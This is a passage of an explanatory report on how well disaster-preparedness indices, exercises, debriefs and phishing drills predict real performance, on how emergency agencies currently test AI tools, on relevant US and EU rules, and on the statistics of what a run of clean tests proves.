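One part of the index measures whether countries exercise their response plans. Ledesma and colleagues found no significant association between this item and deaths. The estimate pointed towards fewer deaths in countries that exercise, but the margin of error was wide, so it is weak evidence either way. By far the strongest association was with the risk environment, a category that includes government effectiveness and public confidence in government. The researchers tested each category separately, so they cannot show that the risk environment matters independently of the others.

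In *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) think critics have applied the wrong test. The scores are meant to show countries what they lack. A laboratory network, for example, may be necessary for a good response but not sufficient, because leaders still have to use it. They also doubt that anyone can expect reliable predictions in such a complicated and changing situation.

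This is a good defence of using the scores to find gaps, but the scores can still be tested. If a capacity is necessary, countries without it should nearly always do badly, even if some countries that have it also do badly. Researchers could look for that pattern once they have trustworthy counts of deaths in poor countries. Until then, a high score is weak evidence that a country will cope.

The same reasoning applies to a readiness checklist for an AI tool. A county with a signed contract, a trained night shift and a tested fallback should have fewer failures than one with none of these, but the number of items ticked will not predict how the next flood goes. An insurer or regulator that wants to compare counties by such a score should first check whether it tracks failures in small incidents. Records can also mislead, as the COVID-19 studies show, because a county that logs every refusal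 and outage will appear to have a worse tool than one that logs nothing.

### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke gave the best-known argument against trusting disaster plans in *Mission Improbable* (1999). Clarke examined plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident and protecting Americans in a nuclear war. Nobody had enough experience of such events to know whether the plans could work. Clarke called them "fantasy documents" and argued that they served mainly to persuade the public, regulators and the organizations themselves that somebody was in control. In 2009 the political scientist Thomas Birkland extended the idea to lessons-learned reports, which organizations may write mainly to show that they have done something.

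An exercise can serve the same purpose. Its organizers usually choose the scenario, the date and the standard for success, and they rarely want to embarrass their superiors. They may pick a disaster that the plan covers well and step in when participants get stuck. A vendor's demonstration of an AI tool has the same weakness if the vendor chooses the log file and has already checked that the model will analyse it.

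Some evidence from participants fits this suspicion. Dausey and Moore (2014), in *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, describe 12 tabletop exercises on pandemic influenza, with 558 participants from 14 countries. In each exercise where the question was asked, at least 82% of participants planned to use what they had learned. But participants were least likely to agree that the exercises had found important gaps, with agreement ranging from 50% in China to 77% in Laos. Dausey and Moore suggest that discussion cannot test operations directly, and that participants in some countries may have felt uncomfortable pointing out their government's weaknesses.

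Cygnus is a counterexample, because its report to ministers stated plainly that the country was not ready. The follow-up failed, which seems to be common. Only 13 of the 22 studies reviewed by Ledbury and colleagues reported any corrections made or planned. Clarke's argument therefore applies more strongly to organizations that treat the exercise as the end of the job than to exercises in general.

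Defenders of exercises can also reply that an exercise can be worthwhile without predicting performance. The staff in Manchester who fixed the blood supply benefited from Socrates whether or not it could have predicted their performance that night. If a two-hour drill reveals that an emergency account has expired, renewing the account may be worth more than the two hours, even if the drill's overall score means nothing. This argument applies only to faults that somebody then fixes, and it doesn't justify using a successful exercise to assure the public that an organization is ready.

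An outsider can get a fair idea of which kind of exercise an organization runs by asking how many of its last ten went badly and what it changed afterwards. If none went badly, the exercises were probably too easy.

### Why better evidence is hard to get

Major incidents are too rare for most organizations to learn much from their own records. If a hospital has a 2% chance each year of receiving a large number of casualties at once, researchers would need to follow 100 hospitals for ten years to observe about 20 such events. In that time the hospitals would replace many of their staff and most of their software. The Manchester study was possible only because the bombing came within two months of the exercises, and several staff said they remembered what to do because the exercises were so recent. One who had run through the routine "like clockwork" could not say whether it would have been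 the same six months later.

Even when an incident follows an exercise, other things have usually changed in between. Two months after the Pam exercise, Hurricane Ivan threatened New Orleans, and traffic jams during the evacuation led Louisiana to revise its evacuation routes. Many more people then got out before Katrina. An analyst who compared the Katrina evacuation with the Pam exercise might credit the exercise with an improvement that was due more to the changes made after Ivan.

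Repairs made after a test also complicate the comparison. Suppose ten counties test their AI translation tools and five fail. Those five repair the faults and then do as well as the others in the next flood. A researcher would find no relationship between test results and real performance, although the tests had worked as intended. To avoid this, researchers would have to record which faults each county fixed and compare only the remaining faults with performance in the flood.

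A control group would help with most of these problems, but few officials would agree to leave half their hospitals unprepared. They might agree to randomize the order in which hospitals hold the exercise. A region that cannot exercise all of its 40 hospitals in one year could draw lots to choose the first 20, then compare the two groups if an incident occurs before the other 20 have held theirs. The comparison should use records made at the time, such as logs of how long it took to get the first patient into surgery after the first alert, instead of a survey months later.

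Small incidents provide evidence sooner. A hospital may never suffer a cyberattack that shuts it down, but its security team probably investigates a suspicious login or an infected laptop every week. If the team uses its AI tool in these investigations and records the time taken, the refusals and the mistakes, it can see within a few months whether staff who do well in drills also do well in real incidents. Good results would not prove that the tool will cope with a major attack, when many machines fail at once and the network may be down. But if drill scores do not predict performance in small incidents, there is little reason to expect them to predict it in a major one.

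## Experiments on drills and debriefs

Researchers can test whether practice helps without waiting for a disaster. They run a drill or a review and then measure how people perform. Most of these studies measure performance in another simulation, though, and only a few get close to real work.

### Two exercises at four Swiss pharmacies

Schumacher, Senhaji and colleagues (2022), in *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, ran two exercises at each of four hospital pharmacies. The first simulated a crash between a bus, a truck and other vehicles that injured about 50 people, some of them contaminated with chemicals. The second, at least four months later, simulated a terrorist attack with the nerve gas sarin in a railway station, followed by a shooting and a bomb. Hospital departments urgently demanded drugs, antidotes and advice. Four assessors recorded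 which of the expected actions the pharmacy staff carried out, and how well.

| Pharmacy | Had a disaster plan at the start | Expected actions completed | Time to assemble the crisis team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 62%, then 75% | 50 minutes, then 5 |
| B | No | 66%, then 83% | Never assembled, then 4 minutes |
| C | No | 76%, then 91% | 15 minutes, then 5 |
| D | Yes | 71%, then 85% | 5 minutes both times |
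| Average | | 69%, then 84% | 23 minutes, then 5 |

The average of 23 minutes seems to leave out pharmacy B, which never formed a team in the first exercise, so the real improvement was larger than published. Much of it probably came from writing plans. Pharmacy D already had a written plan and took five minutes from the start, and the other three wrote plans after their first exercise and then matched that time. New plans explain the rise in completed actions less well, because pharmacy D gained 14 percentage points, about as much as the others.

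It is hard to tell what caused that rise, because every pharmacy did the crash first and the attack second, and the study had no comparison group. Staff may have become better at handling disasters, but they may also have become better at exercises, since by the second one they knew how an exercise runs and had received a report on what the assessors wanted to see. The attack may also have been the easier scenario to score well on. The assessors, who included each pharmacy's own chief, knew they were watching the second attempt and may have expected progress.

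To guard against the most basic form of familiarity, Schumacher and colleagues changed the scenario, and only the chief pharmacist knew that a second exercise was coming. They also point out that pharmacies C and D went through the first wave of COVID-19 between their two exercises. That is probably less of a problem than it might be, since A and B improved by about the same amount without that experience.

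If two of the pharmacies had started with the attack, the researchers could have checked whether one scenario was easier. To separate learning from familiarity, they would have needed pharmacies that went through the first exercise without feedback, or a measure from ordinary work, such as the time to deliver an urgent antidote. The study is good evidence that one exercise can prompt an organization to write a plan and assemble a team quickly, but weaker evidence that the staff would handle a real attack better.

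### What reviews add

Each Swiss exercise ended with a discussion of what had gone well and badly. Researchers have studied this step, the debrief or after-action review, far more thoroughly than the exercises themselves. Keiser and Arthur (2020), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)*, combined the results of 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. A review often takes less than half an hour, yet the average effect was large, at 0.79 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person or team with a review would do better than about 79% of those without one.

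An earlier meta-analysis, from 2013, found an effect on performance of 0.67 across 46 samples. People sometimes quote this as a 25% improvement, as Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2022) do in *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*. The 25% refers to rank, since an effect of 0.67 moves an average performer from the 50th percentile of the group to about the 75th. It does not mean that anybody completes 25% more of the task or finishes 25% sooner.

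Most of these results come from simulations. Only six of the 46 samples in the 2013 analysis came from real work, although the average effect in those six was still 0.56. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, also notes that most of the rigorous studies took place in training. It lists satisfaction and confidence among the outcomes that Keiser and Arthur counted, so their larger figure does not measure job performance alone.

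Reviews consistently worked better when they matched their purpose, with teams reviewing the team's performance and individuals reviewing their own. An objective record of the event, such as a video, also helped consistently. Teams did best when they led their own reviews. The 2013 analysis had favoured an outside facilitator, but it contained very few reviews without one. Highly structured reviews worked better in the military but not in healthcare, a finding QIC-WD simplifies by saying that structure does not matter.

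In a drill with an AI tool, an automatic log can serve as this record. It may show that the team spent eleven minutes rewording a blocked question, when everyone remembers spending two or three.

Studies usually measure the benefit of a debriefing soon afterwards. In *Effect of Computer Debriefing on Acquisition and Retention of Learning*, a randomized trial on resuscitating newborns, people who had a computer-based debriefing scored higher on skills such as teamwork in a first simulated session (P = 0.02). They also scored higher in a second session, but the difference was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.08).

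Muñoz and colleagues tested how well skills lasted over a longer period. They had students practise escaping from a burning building in a computer simulation and randomly assigned about half of them to a ten-minute guided review after each of four sessions. The rest read unrelated passages. When 84 of the students returned about 12 weeks later, those who had done the reviews had lost slightly more of their skill than the others, though chance could explain the difference. This is weak evidence about how long a review's benefit lasts, because the reviews had not clearly sped up learning and there was little extra skill to lose.

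The students who took part in the reviews did feel they had learned more. Across both groups, those who reported the most learning improved fastest during practice and then lost the most over the 12 weeks. This is another reason not to judge a drill by what staff say about it afterwards.

Muñoz and colleagues also describe an older trial with anaesthetists, in which a single review raised scores by 3.5% in a simulation six to nine months later. The control group's scores did not change. A small lasting benefit seems possible, but few studies have looked for one.

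### Fake phishing emails in real inboxes

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many organizations prepare their staff by sending them harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks lands on a page that explains the mistake. This is a drill with an instant debrief, so we would expect good results based on the research on reviews.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested phishing training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. Every employee received one imitation phishing email in each of eight monthly rounds in 2023. The hospital had randomly assigned employees to see one of four kinds of training page when they clicked or, in a control group, only an error message. The researchers counted clicks on the later emails. These were also fake, but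 they arrived without warning in real inboxes during ordinary work, so the results are much closer to real behaviour than a simulator score.

The training barely helped, as employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The hospital's compulsory annual security course did not seem to help either, since a non-randomized comparison found that people who had just completed it clicked about as often as people who had taken it a year before.

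The effect was small partly because only people who clicked saw any training. Fewer than one in ten clicked in the first month, so most of the "trained" employees began the second month with no training. The 1.7-point figure is a fair measure of the whole programme, but it understates what the page might do for somebody who reads it.

More than half of the visits to the training ended within ten seconds, and employees completed it only 24% of the time. Those who finished an interactive version, which made them answer questions about an example email, were 19% less likely to click later than those who saw it but did not finish. The finishers may have been more careful people already. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who finished a plain information page did not improve. But answering every question takes more patience than scrolling to the bottom of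 a page, so the two groups of finishers may have differed from the start.

Attention probably explains much of the gap between this result and the research on reviews. The students in the fire simulation spent ten minutes reviewing each session with a research assistant, while the typical hospital employee closed the page almost at once. Ho and colleagues describe earlier laboratory studies of phishing in which volunteers spent several minutes on the material, 15 in one case, and became much better at spotting fakes. Those studies also taught people about phishing, so the subject alone cannot explain the gap.

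The tests also differed. A volunteer who has been told to look for fake emails will find more of them than a nurse clearing an inbox between patients. Someone in a simulation also knows they are expected to perform, while the nurse first has to notice that something is happening. None of these experiments varied attention and awareness separately, so it is unclear which matters more.

The hospital needed a control group because some of its emails were more tempting than others. If it had sent everyone the vacation email first and the password email last, clicks would have fallen from about 31% to 2%, and the training would have seemed to work even if nobody had read it. A baseline round before the training, which the company in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) used in its year-long programme, solves this only if the later emails are equally tempting. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026)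 describes a related problem. People who click repeatedly may be permanently easier to fool, and they also get the most training, so simply counting repeat clicks cannot show whether the training works.

The study covers one employer and counts clicks, not stolen passwords. It also does not examine whether training makes staff report suspicious emails sooner, which could help a security team more than a slightly lower click rate.

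### Unannounced calls to health departments

Some drills measure the real service directly. American health departments need to take urgent reports of disease at any hour, and in 2006 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that a trained professional respond within 30 minutes. Dausey, Chandra and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Measuring the performance of telephone-based disease surveillance systems in local health departments* by phoning a random sample of 74 departments without warning. According to HealthDay, the callers posed as local doctors or nurses with an urgent case and made 596 calls over six months.

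The patient was imaginary, but the calls went through the department's real switchboard or answering service to whoever was on duty. CIDRAP reports that many departments considered the 30-minute standard unrealistic, but that a significant number would have missed even a 60-minute limit. The CDC later shortened its guideline to 15 minutes.

The calls also suggested a likely remedy, which is to make one person responsible for each call. In RAND's *Live Operators Crucial Factor for Public Health Department Disease-Reporting Hotlines* (2008), Dausey explains that this seemed to work better than a recorded menu, which can send a caller to someone who is out of the office that day. The departments with live operators weren't chosen at random, so they may have been better run in other ways too. Still, a department can try a live operator without waiting for better evidence.

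An earlier manual, *Test to Evaluate Public Health Disease Reporting Systems* (Dausey, Lurie and colleagues, 2005), explains how a department can run such calls itself. The researchers refined the method at 20 local agencies over ten months. The caller asks for the official on duty, notes how long it takes to reach that person, and then explains that the call was a test. In the least realistic version, staff know the month of the test and the caller says immediately that the call is a test. In the most realistic version, staff get no notice and the caller stays in role until the right official is on the line.

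The manual recommends spacing out the calls, using a phone with a local number, and asking anyone who takes a call not to tell colleagues about it. Its firmest rule is that the caller must never hang up before making clear to the official that the case is not real. Otherwise the department could begin responding to an outbreak that does not exist, much as an officer in Hawaii mistook a missile drill for an attack.

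This kind of drill requires little more than a phone and some trained callers, and it tests far more of the real system than a discussion around a table. But a department that answers within two minutes could still handle the outbreak badly.

### Practising with an AI tool

None of these experiments involved an AI tool, but some of the results probably apply to AI tools too. Switching to a fallback after an obvious refusal resembles assembling a crisis team. In both cases the steps are known, somebody has to carry them out quickly, and the first attempt may fail for trivial reasons. An officer might take 50 minutes to find the password for the second model in the first drill and five minutes in the next. As in the pharmacies, much of the gain would probably come from writing the steps down and fixing account access.

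Noticing a partial answer or a switch to a weaker model is more like spotting a phishing email, because nothing seems wrong. The hospital results suggest that a training page telling staff to watch for such failures would do little. A prominent label on the screen should work better. Ho and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about phishing and suggest spending on technical protection, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website.

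Skills also fade, though studies differ on how fast. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which scores on security quizzes returned to their old level four to five months after training, and one in which the benefit disappeared within a month. Schumacher and colleagues report that one Swiss pharmacy kept its improvements in a third exercise held after six months under a different leader, but they give no figures. The pharmacy still had its written plan, which may have helped. An office could find a sensible interval between drills for its own staff by having some repeat the switch after one month and others after four, then comparing their times.

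Those repeat tests should come without notice. Staff who know a test is on Tuesday can renew the password on Monday and make sure the most experienced officer is on shift, so the result will show how they perform at their best. An office can measure the difference by announcing half of its tests, chosen at random. If the switch takes five minutes with notice and 25 without, the office should plan for 25.

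## How emergency agencies test AI now: field tests, surveys and rules

Two government-funded projects, one American and one European, have set out to test AI with working emergency services. Neither appears to have published figures on how well a tool or its users performed.

### Three American exercises with imagined tools

The US Department of Homeland Security pays Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government research centre, to study how technology could change emergency operations centres. In *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*, Betzsold, Otte and colleagues (2025) describe three exercises that the laboratory held in spring 2025. Participants invented tools they would like to have. None of the activities described involved trying a working tool on an emergency task, although they write in their summary that the exercises evaluated emerging technologies "through practical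 applications".

| Site | Theme | Imagined tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nashua, New Hampshire | AI | 5 | A program that starts collecting material for the after-action review as soon as an incident begins |
| Boulder, Colorado | Information sharing | 5 | A simulator that shows how a failure in one town would affect its neighbours |
| Seattle, Washington | Cooperation between organizations | 3 | A system that drafts and translates alerts from live data |

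The participants included emergency managers, firefighters, police and staff from hospitals and utilities. In small groups, they identified problems in their work while facilitators kept asking "why" to find the causes. They then watched demonstrations of new technologies and assembled an imaginary tool from cards that listed what it could do, what it would look like and how people would control it. Finally, they discussed how a fully functional version would change their work and how it might cause harm.

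The organizers therefore had participants assume what a readiness test is meant to check. The groups still thought of many dangers, including false warnings from the alert system, criminals taking it over, and staff no longer checking its drafts. None of the 13 descriptions mentions a model refusing a request.

The exercises also concentrated on mitigation, the long-term work of reducing the damage from future disasters. Betzsold and colleagues chose it because they expected technology to bring a high return there and because agencies tend to neglect it. But several of the imagined tools, such as the alert system, are meant for use during a disaster, when staff have far less time to notice a mistake.

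These exercises tested concepts, and only partially. Specialists at the laboratory limited the cards to technologies they considered feasible within five to ten years. The study did not cover cost, law or politics, and the groups ran out of time to finish assessing two of the 13 tools. The laboratory recruited participants from its own network and from people who had shown interest in the programme, so the participants were probably keener on technology than most of their colleagues.

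This was a reasonable way to find out what users want before anybody writes software, and some of the findings are useful for testing. The most common reason participants gave for not adopting a tool was that staff would not know how to use it. Participants found tools easiest to use when they used them every day, and thought staff would hesitate to use one that came out only in emergencies. That is another reason to use a fallback for some routine work.

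They also wanted AI to act like a capable intern, who follows instructions and whose supervisor checks the work. An office can test whether supervisors would catch the AI's mistakes by planting a few errors in a draft situation report and counting how many the duty officer finds.

Other questions needed a working prototype. A group in Boulder wanted staff to fetch information when they needed it, because constant notifications would overwhelm them. A group in Seattle wanted the system to push suggested alerts to staff, and Betzsold and colleagues recommend the same in their conclusions. Either design could be better, and more discussion is unlikely to show which. An office could try both with the same simulated storm and count the important messages that staff miss. A year earlier, the laboratory had proposed a testbed for emergency management technology, where such work could be done.

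### The Valencia flood exercise

The European project LEAD-PRO went further by giving emergency crews real equipment to use. It is developing AI-supported tools to help police and other emergency services share information and coordinate their work. According to esmartcity.es (2025), it had a budget of €1.5 million, most or all of it from the European Union, and was due to run from September 2024 to August 2026. It chose La Torre, a district of Valencia that flooded in October 2024, for a large exercise in June 2026.

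ISACA, an international association for IT professionals and a project partner, announced the plan. Police, firefighters and civil protection teams would respond to a simulated flood, evacuate a school and search for missing people. Drones and street cameras would supply pictures, a live map would show the situation, and AI would analyse the information and send alerts to a command post.

The exercise took place, but the sources disagree about the day. ISACA gave June 17, while Diari Valencia's *Valencia Hosts International Summit to Improve Disaster Response* gave June 19. On June 19, the news agency Europa Press released police drone footage of the pilot in *Policía Local, Bomberos y Protección Civil organizan un simulacro de inundación* (2026). In a second Europa Press video, *Se organiza un simulacro para practicar la coordinación de recursos* (2026), a police commissioner explains the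 evacuation.

None of these accounts gives results, such as how long the evacuation took, how many of the AI's alerts were correct, or whether commanders acted on any of them. The project may have sent such results to the European Commission, which funds it, or may publish them later.

An earlier pilot in Kaunas, Lithuania, involved more than 300 officers from six countries. ISACA says the pilot validated the system "under real-world conditions", but gives no measurements or standard the system had to meet. ISACA also leads the project's work on training and certifying officers, so it has an interest in the project's success. Although its statement is good evidence that officers used the system, it is weak evidence that the system helped them.

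The Valencia exercise could in principle have tested both the tool and the staff. But the plan introduced drones, cameras, a live map and AI analysis together, so even a very fast evacuation would not show that the AI had helped. The organizers could have isolated the AI's effect as the Copenhagen researchers did, by hiding its alerts from commanders in a random half of the search sectors.

The exercise was less likely to be a hard test because the project scheduled it around an international summit in the same week, with guests from the European Commission, the project's funder. The announced programme does not mention cutting the network or switching off the AI halfway through.

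### What vendors can show a buyer

Most emergency offices will never take part in a research project, so they depend on what vendors can tell them. Jensen and colleagues examined this for the Markle Foundation, a private American foundation that started an initiative in 2025 to help emergency managers adopt AI. They divided emergency management into 45 areas of work, with 20 in response, 16 in recovery and nine in preparedness. They found 1,892 possible products and narrowed these to 1,179 from 717 companies.

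Each of the 45 areas had at least nine products, but about 53% of the products support response, 36% recovery and only 12% preparedness. The researchers call the analysis of an organization's own capabilities the most underserved area, because most products there list staff skills rather than estimate whether, for instance, a county could evacuate 100,000 people in 12 hours. They found no AI product that helps an office decide what to exercise and in what order.

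Vendors can usually show that their products are in use. Jensen and colleagues found that 47% of products were used at several sites and another 27% in many countries, while only 5% were still in a pilot. They warn that this is not evidence of good performance. Some of this use is also unrelated to emergencies, since the products used in many countries are mostly general office and cloud software. Only about half of all the products were built for emergency management or had a documented use in it.

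Independent evidence is much scarcer. For fewer than 1% of the products, the company claimed to follow either of two leading standards for managing AI responsibly. Only one of these, ISO/IEC 42001, allows an outside auditor to certify a company. The certificate covers how the company manages its AI, so a county could not use it to judge whether a product can translate a flood warning. About 60% of the companies publish some evidence of how they reduce security risks, such as a certificate, but some certified companies had still suffered break-ins.

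The study did not measure how well any product performs, and the team's use of LLMs to find products favoured companies with a strong online presence. The team says researchers still need to find out whether LLMs can do emergency management tasks effectively, and under what conditions.

Jensen and colleagues propose an independent centre that would evaluate products for emergency managers, much as *Consumer Reports* does for shoppers. The US National Research Council made a similar proposal for disaster technology in 2007, but Jensen and colleagues found no prominent centre of this kind for AI. Such a centre would spare thousands of small offices from repeating the same basic tests. It could check whether a model refuses questions about chlorine leaks, for example, but each office would still have to test its own accounts, software and night shift.

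The difficulty of finding prices is another obstacle to arranging a fallback. Most vendors do not publish them, and when the researchers found any, they were often in the minutes of local council meetings or in other governments' contracts. The researchers decided that their cost estimates were too unreliable to publish. An emergency manager deciding whether a second tool is worth its price will probably have to ask each vendor for a quote.

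### Who has AI, and who could test it

Jensen and colleagues take their adoption figures mainly from a national survey that Argonne National Laboratory published in July 2025. In the survey, 11% of local emergency offices and 11% of state ones had their own AI tools. When tools available through another organization are included, 58% of state offices had some access, but fewer than a quarter of local offices did. Local offices serving more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to have access as those serving fewer than 50,000.

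These numbers are old for such a fast-moving technology, and today's are probably higher. State governments' technology departments have reported that their use of generative AI grew by more than half in a year. The survey also asked about access, which may mean anything from a tool that staff use on every shift to a subscription that nobody uses.

There seems to be no count of how many offices test their AI tools, but staffing figures suggest that many could do little testing. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) cites the Argonne survey's finding that more than half of local emergency agencies have at most one full-time employee. Nearly a quarter have nobody assigned only to emergency management. A person who works alone cannot run an unannounced test, because they would be testing themselves.

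A neighbouring county could solve that problem by running the test by phone, and the two offices could take turns. State offices could also help, but only 3% of them supplied AI tools to local or tribal offices, the lowest share for any technology in the survey.

Greenberg and Anderson wrote their report for Aspen Digital, a partner in the Markle Foundation's initiative. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Aspen Digital held workshops and interviews with 49 people, including emergency managers, other officials and researchers, from 37 organizations. The participants came up with 40 possible uses for AI and considered planning and situational awareness the most pressing needs. Emergency managers especially hoped AI would relieve them of administrative work such as managing grants.

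They also doubted that current models were accurate and reliable enough, and worried that staff would lose the habit of using their own judgement. These doubts are reasonable, given how little public evidence there is on how the tools perform. The 49 participants were not a random sample, so the workshops are better evidence of what experienced people worry about than of how common each worry is. As in the American exercises, participants discussed what AI might do without measuring its performance.

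Purchasing rules could require testing before a tool comes into use, but they are patchy. According to Jensen and colleagues, about 42% of American states have an official policy on the government's use of AI, and about 41% had adopted special contract terms for buying it by 2025. Local governments sometimes get AI tools outside the normal process, through a purchasing card, a free subscription or a donation. The same tool may therefore get a long review in one town and almost none in the next, and staff could come to depend on it before anyone has read the contract.

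### Stated and measured readiness

Jensen and colleagues offer two checklists that partly fill this gap. Buyers use one to ask vendors what tests they ran, what errors they found, what happens when the system fails, and whether they notify customers if they replace the underlying model. Neither checklist covers refusals. Buyers should also ask which emergency requests the model or its filters declined in testing, and what staff would see on the screen when that happened.

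In the other checklist, an office rates itself "ready", "partially ready" or "not ready" on a series of points. Even an honest manager can easily misjudge the office's readiness, so the checklist is more useful as a list of things to measure.

| What the checklist asks | What a "ready" answer may rest on | What the office could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Are there fallback procedures? | A page in the emergency plan | Minutes until the night officer gets a usable answer from the second tool |
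| Can staff check the output before acting on it? | A rule that somebody must check it | The share of planted errors that the duty officer finds |
| Do staff have the technical skills? | Attendance at a course | The share of staff who can sign in and finish the task without help |

Self-ratings can still save time, because an office that says it has no fallback does not need a drill to find that out. But a favourable answer needs checking, especially if the manager's budget or reputation depends on it.

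### What the law requires

In the United States, the main federal rule on testing AI before use is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Its examples include safety-critical functions of emergency services. Before using such a tool, a federal agency must run tests that reflect the results expected in the real world. An agency that cannot inspect the model may instead send it questions and study the answers. The memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to comply and allows waivers.

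The rule binds only federal agencies, so it covers FEMA but not a county emergency office. It may also exclude much of what emergency staff want an LLM to do. For example, a draft situation report that an official rewrites is probably not the principal basis for a decision, even though a missing draft could delay one.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also applies to local services. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, fire or ambulance crews or set their priorities, or sort emergency patients by urgency. The software tested in Copenhagen would probably count as high-risk, but a tool that only translates flood warnings probably would not. Suppliers must test high-risk systems before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance. A call centre that uses such a system must follow the supplier's instructions,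 monitor the system and assign trained people to oversee it.

These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this group of systems until December 2, 2027 at the latest. If the postponement became law in time, a call centre does not yet have to meet them in December 2026. Whether or not it did, a centre that is now signing a multi-year contract should ask the supplier to meet them.

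The federal emergency preparedness rule requires American hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, to exercise their emergency plans twice a year, whether or not they use AI. One exercise is normally a full-scale exercise with the local community, or a functional exercise in the hospital if that is not possible. The other can be a tabletop exercise. The hospital must analyse how it responded and revise the plan where necessary. If a hospital activates its plan in a real emergency, it may skip its next full-scale exercise, even if staff did not use its AI tools during that emergency.

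| Rule | Refusals | Loss of access | Switching to a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Not named, though a realistic test could reveal them | Not named | Asks for a fail-safe where practicable, but no drill of the switch |
| EU AI Act | Not named, though tests of accuracy could reveal them | Suppliers must make systems resilient to faults | Mentions backup plans as one way to do this, but requires no drill by the call centre |
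| US hospital rule | Not named | Tested only if the hospital picks such a scenario | The plan needs a second means of communication, but not a second AI tool |

None of the three explicitly requires an organization to rehearse what to do when a tool refuses to answer, a step the Cloud Security Alliance recommends. The two AI rules mainly protect people from harmful decisions by a machine, such as sending an ambulance to the wrong patient. A tool that refuses to answer makes no such decision, so it can meet much of the rules' purpose and still leave an emergency team without help.

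The gap is easiest to close in hospitals, because the rule already requires them to hold exercises. A hospital that uses AI to translate instructions for patients could have the organizer announce, twenty minutes into the exercise, that the tool has stopped responding. Staff would then have to reach an interpreter or a second tool while simulated casualties keep arriving.

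## How much a given number of tests can prove

An American hospital that tests its translation tool only in legally required exercises will have two results a year. To judge how much two successes prove, it has to decide what it wants to measure and then work out how high the tool's failure rate could be if it still passed both tests.

### Measuring reliability instead of counting equipment

Emergency planners often measure readiness by counting plans, vehicles and trained staff. In his 2008 RAND paper *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness*, Brian Jackson argues that these counts measure only the most a response could achieve. An office with 100 breathing sets can send at most 100 people into contaminated air, and fewer if the filters are out of date. In a check Jackson cites, 18 of 19 local health departments reported having a process for taking urgent calls at any hour, but only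 two consistently met the standard when tested.

Jackson would ask how likely the response is to work. RAND's *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations* defines response reliability as the probability that a system will deliver at least a stated level of capability in a future incident. That probability depends on the level chosen. For example, a county might translate one warning within ten minutes 95% of the time, but forty warnings in an hour only half the time. The researchers call a system brittle if its chance of success falls very quickly as demand rises.

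To estimate reliability, analysts map the steps of the response, list the ways each step could fail, and estimate how likely each failure is and how much damage it would do. Some failures stop the response, while others only weaken it. If an evacuation plan depends on one bus that breaks down 20% of the time, the plan is at most 80% reliable. With four buses, losing one cuts capacity by a quarter. Similarly, an expired account makes an AI tool unavailable, while a slow connection usually only reduces how much work it can do.

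The method is hard to apply in full. When the researchers tried it on 70 after-action reports, nearly all about real incidents, they could not take the analysis as far as they had with an invented example. One reason was that the reports did not consistently record how serious each failure was. Jackson also thinks it is unrealistic to expect the method to detect an improvement of a few percentage points. A rough ranking of failures is still enough to show which one to fix first.

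### Why one weak link matters so much

If each of the five links behind the county's flood warning works 95% of the time and they fail independently, all five work at once only about 77% of the time. For the whole chain to work 95% of the time, each link would have to work about 99% of the time.

Suppose the night shift can use the tool only 60% of the time, while each of the other four links still works 95% of the time. The whole chain then works 49% of the time. Improving the four good links to 99% raises that to 58%, but bringing the night shift up to 95% raises it to 77%. Jackson similarly points out that training more bus drivers may achieve nothing if the buses are likely to break down.

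Assuming independence does little harm in this calculation. If failures tend to happen together, the chain works more than 77% of the time, because several failures spoil only one attempt. It would work 95% of the time if all the failures coincided and 75% if none did. Using figures from quiet days is a much bigger mistake. If a storm lowers every link's reliability to 85%, the chain works only 44% of the time.

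### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose a tool fails in a fraction *p* of attempts. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A tool that fails 5% of the time will pass 20 tests in a row about 36% of the time, so 20 clean tests are weak evidence against a 5% failure rate. It will pass 59 in a row 4.8% of the time. By convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate if it would produce a clean run that long less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is called the 95% upper bound.

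| Clean independent tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The hospital's two successful exercises are therefore compatible with a tool that fails three times in four. The hospital would need 59 tests without a failure to support a claim of 95% reliability with 95% confidence.

If more than about 30 tests produce no failures, dividing three by the number of tests gives roughly the highest failure rate that the tests cannot rule out. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but has not shown that the operation is safe.

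With one failure, the same claim requires 93 tests instead of 59, and with two failures it requires 124. An office that discards a failed test because someone mistyped the password, then reports 59 successful ones, has not supported the claim, since people will mistype passwords in emergencies too. If the office repairs a fault, it can start a new series, but the earlier tests don't count toward it because they were run on a different system.

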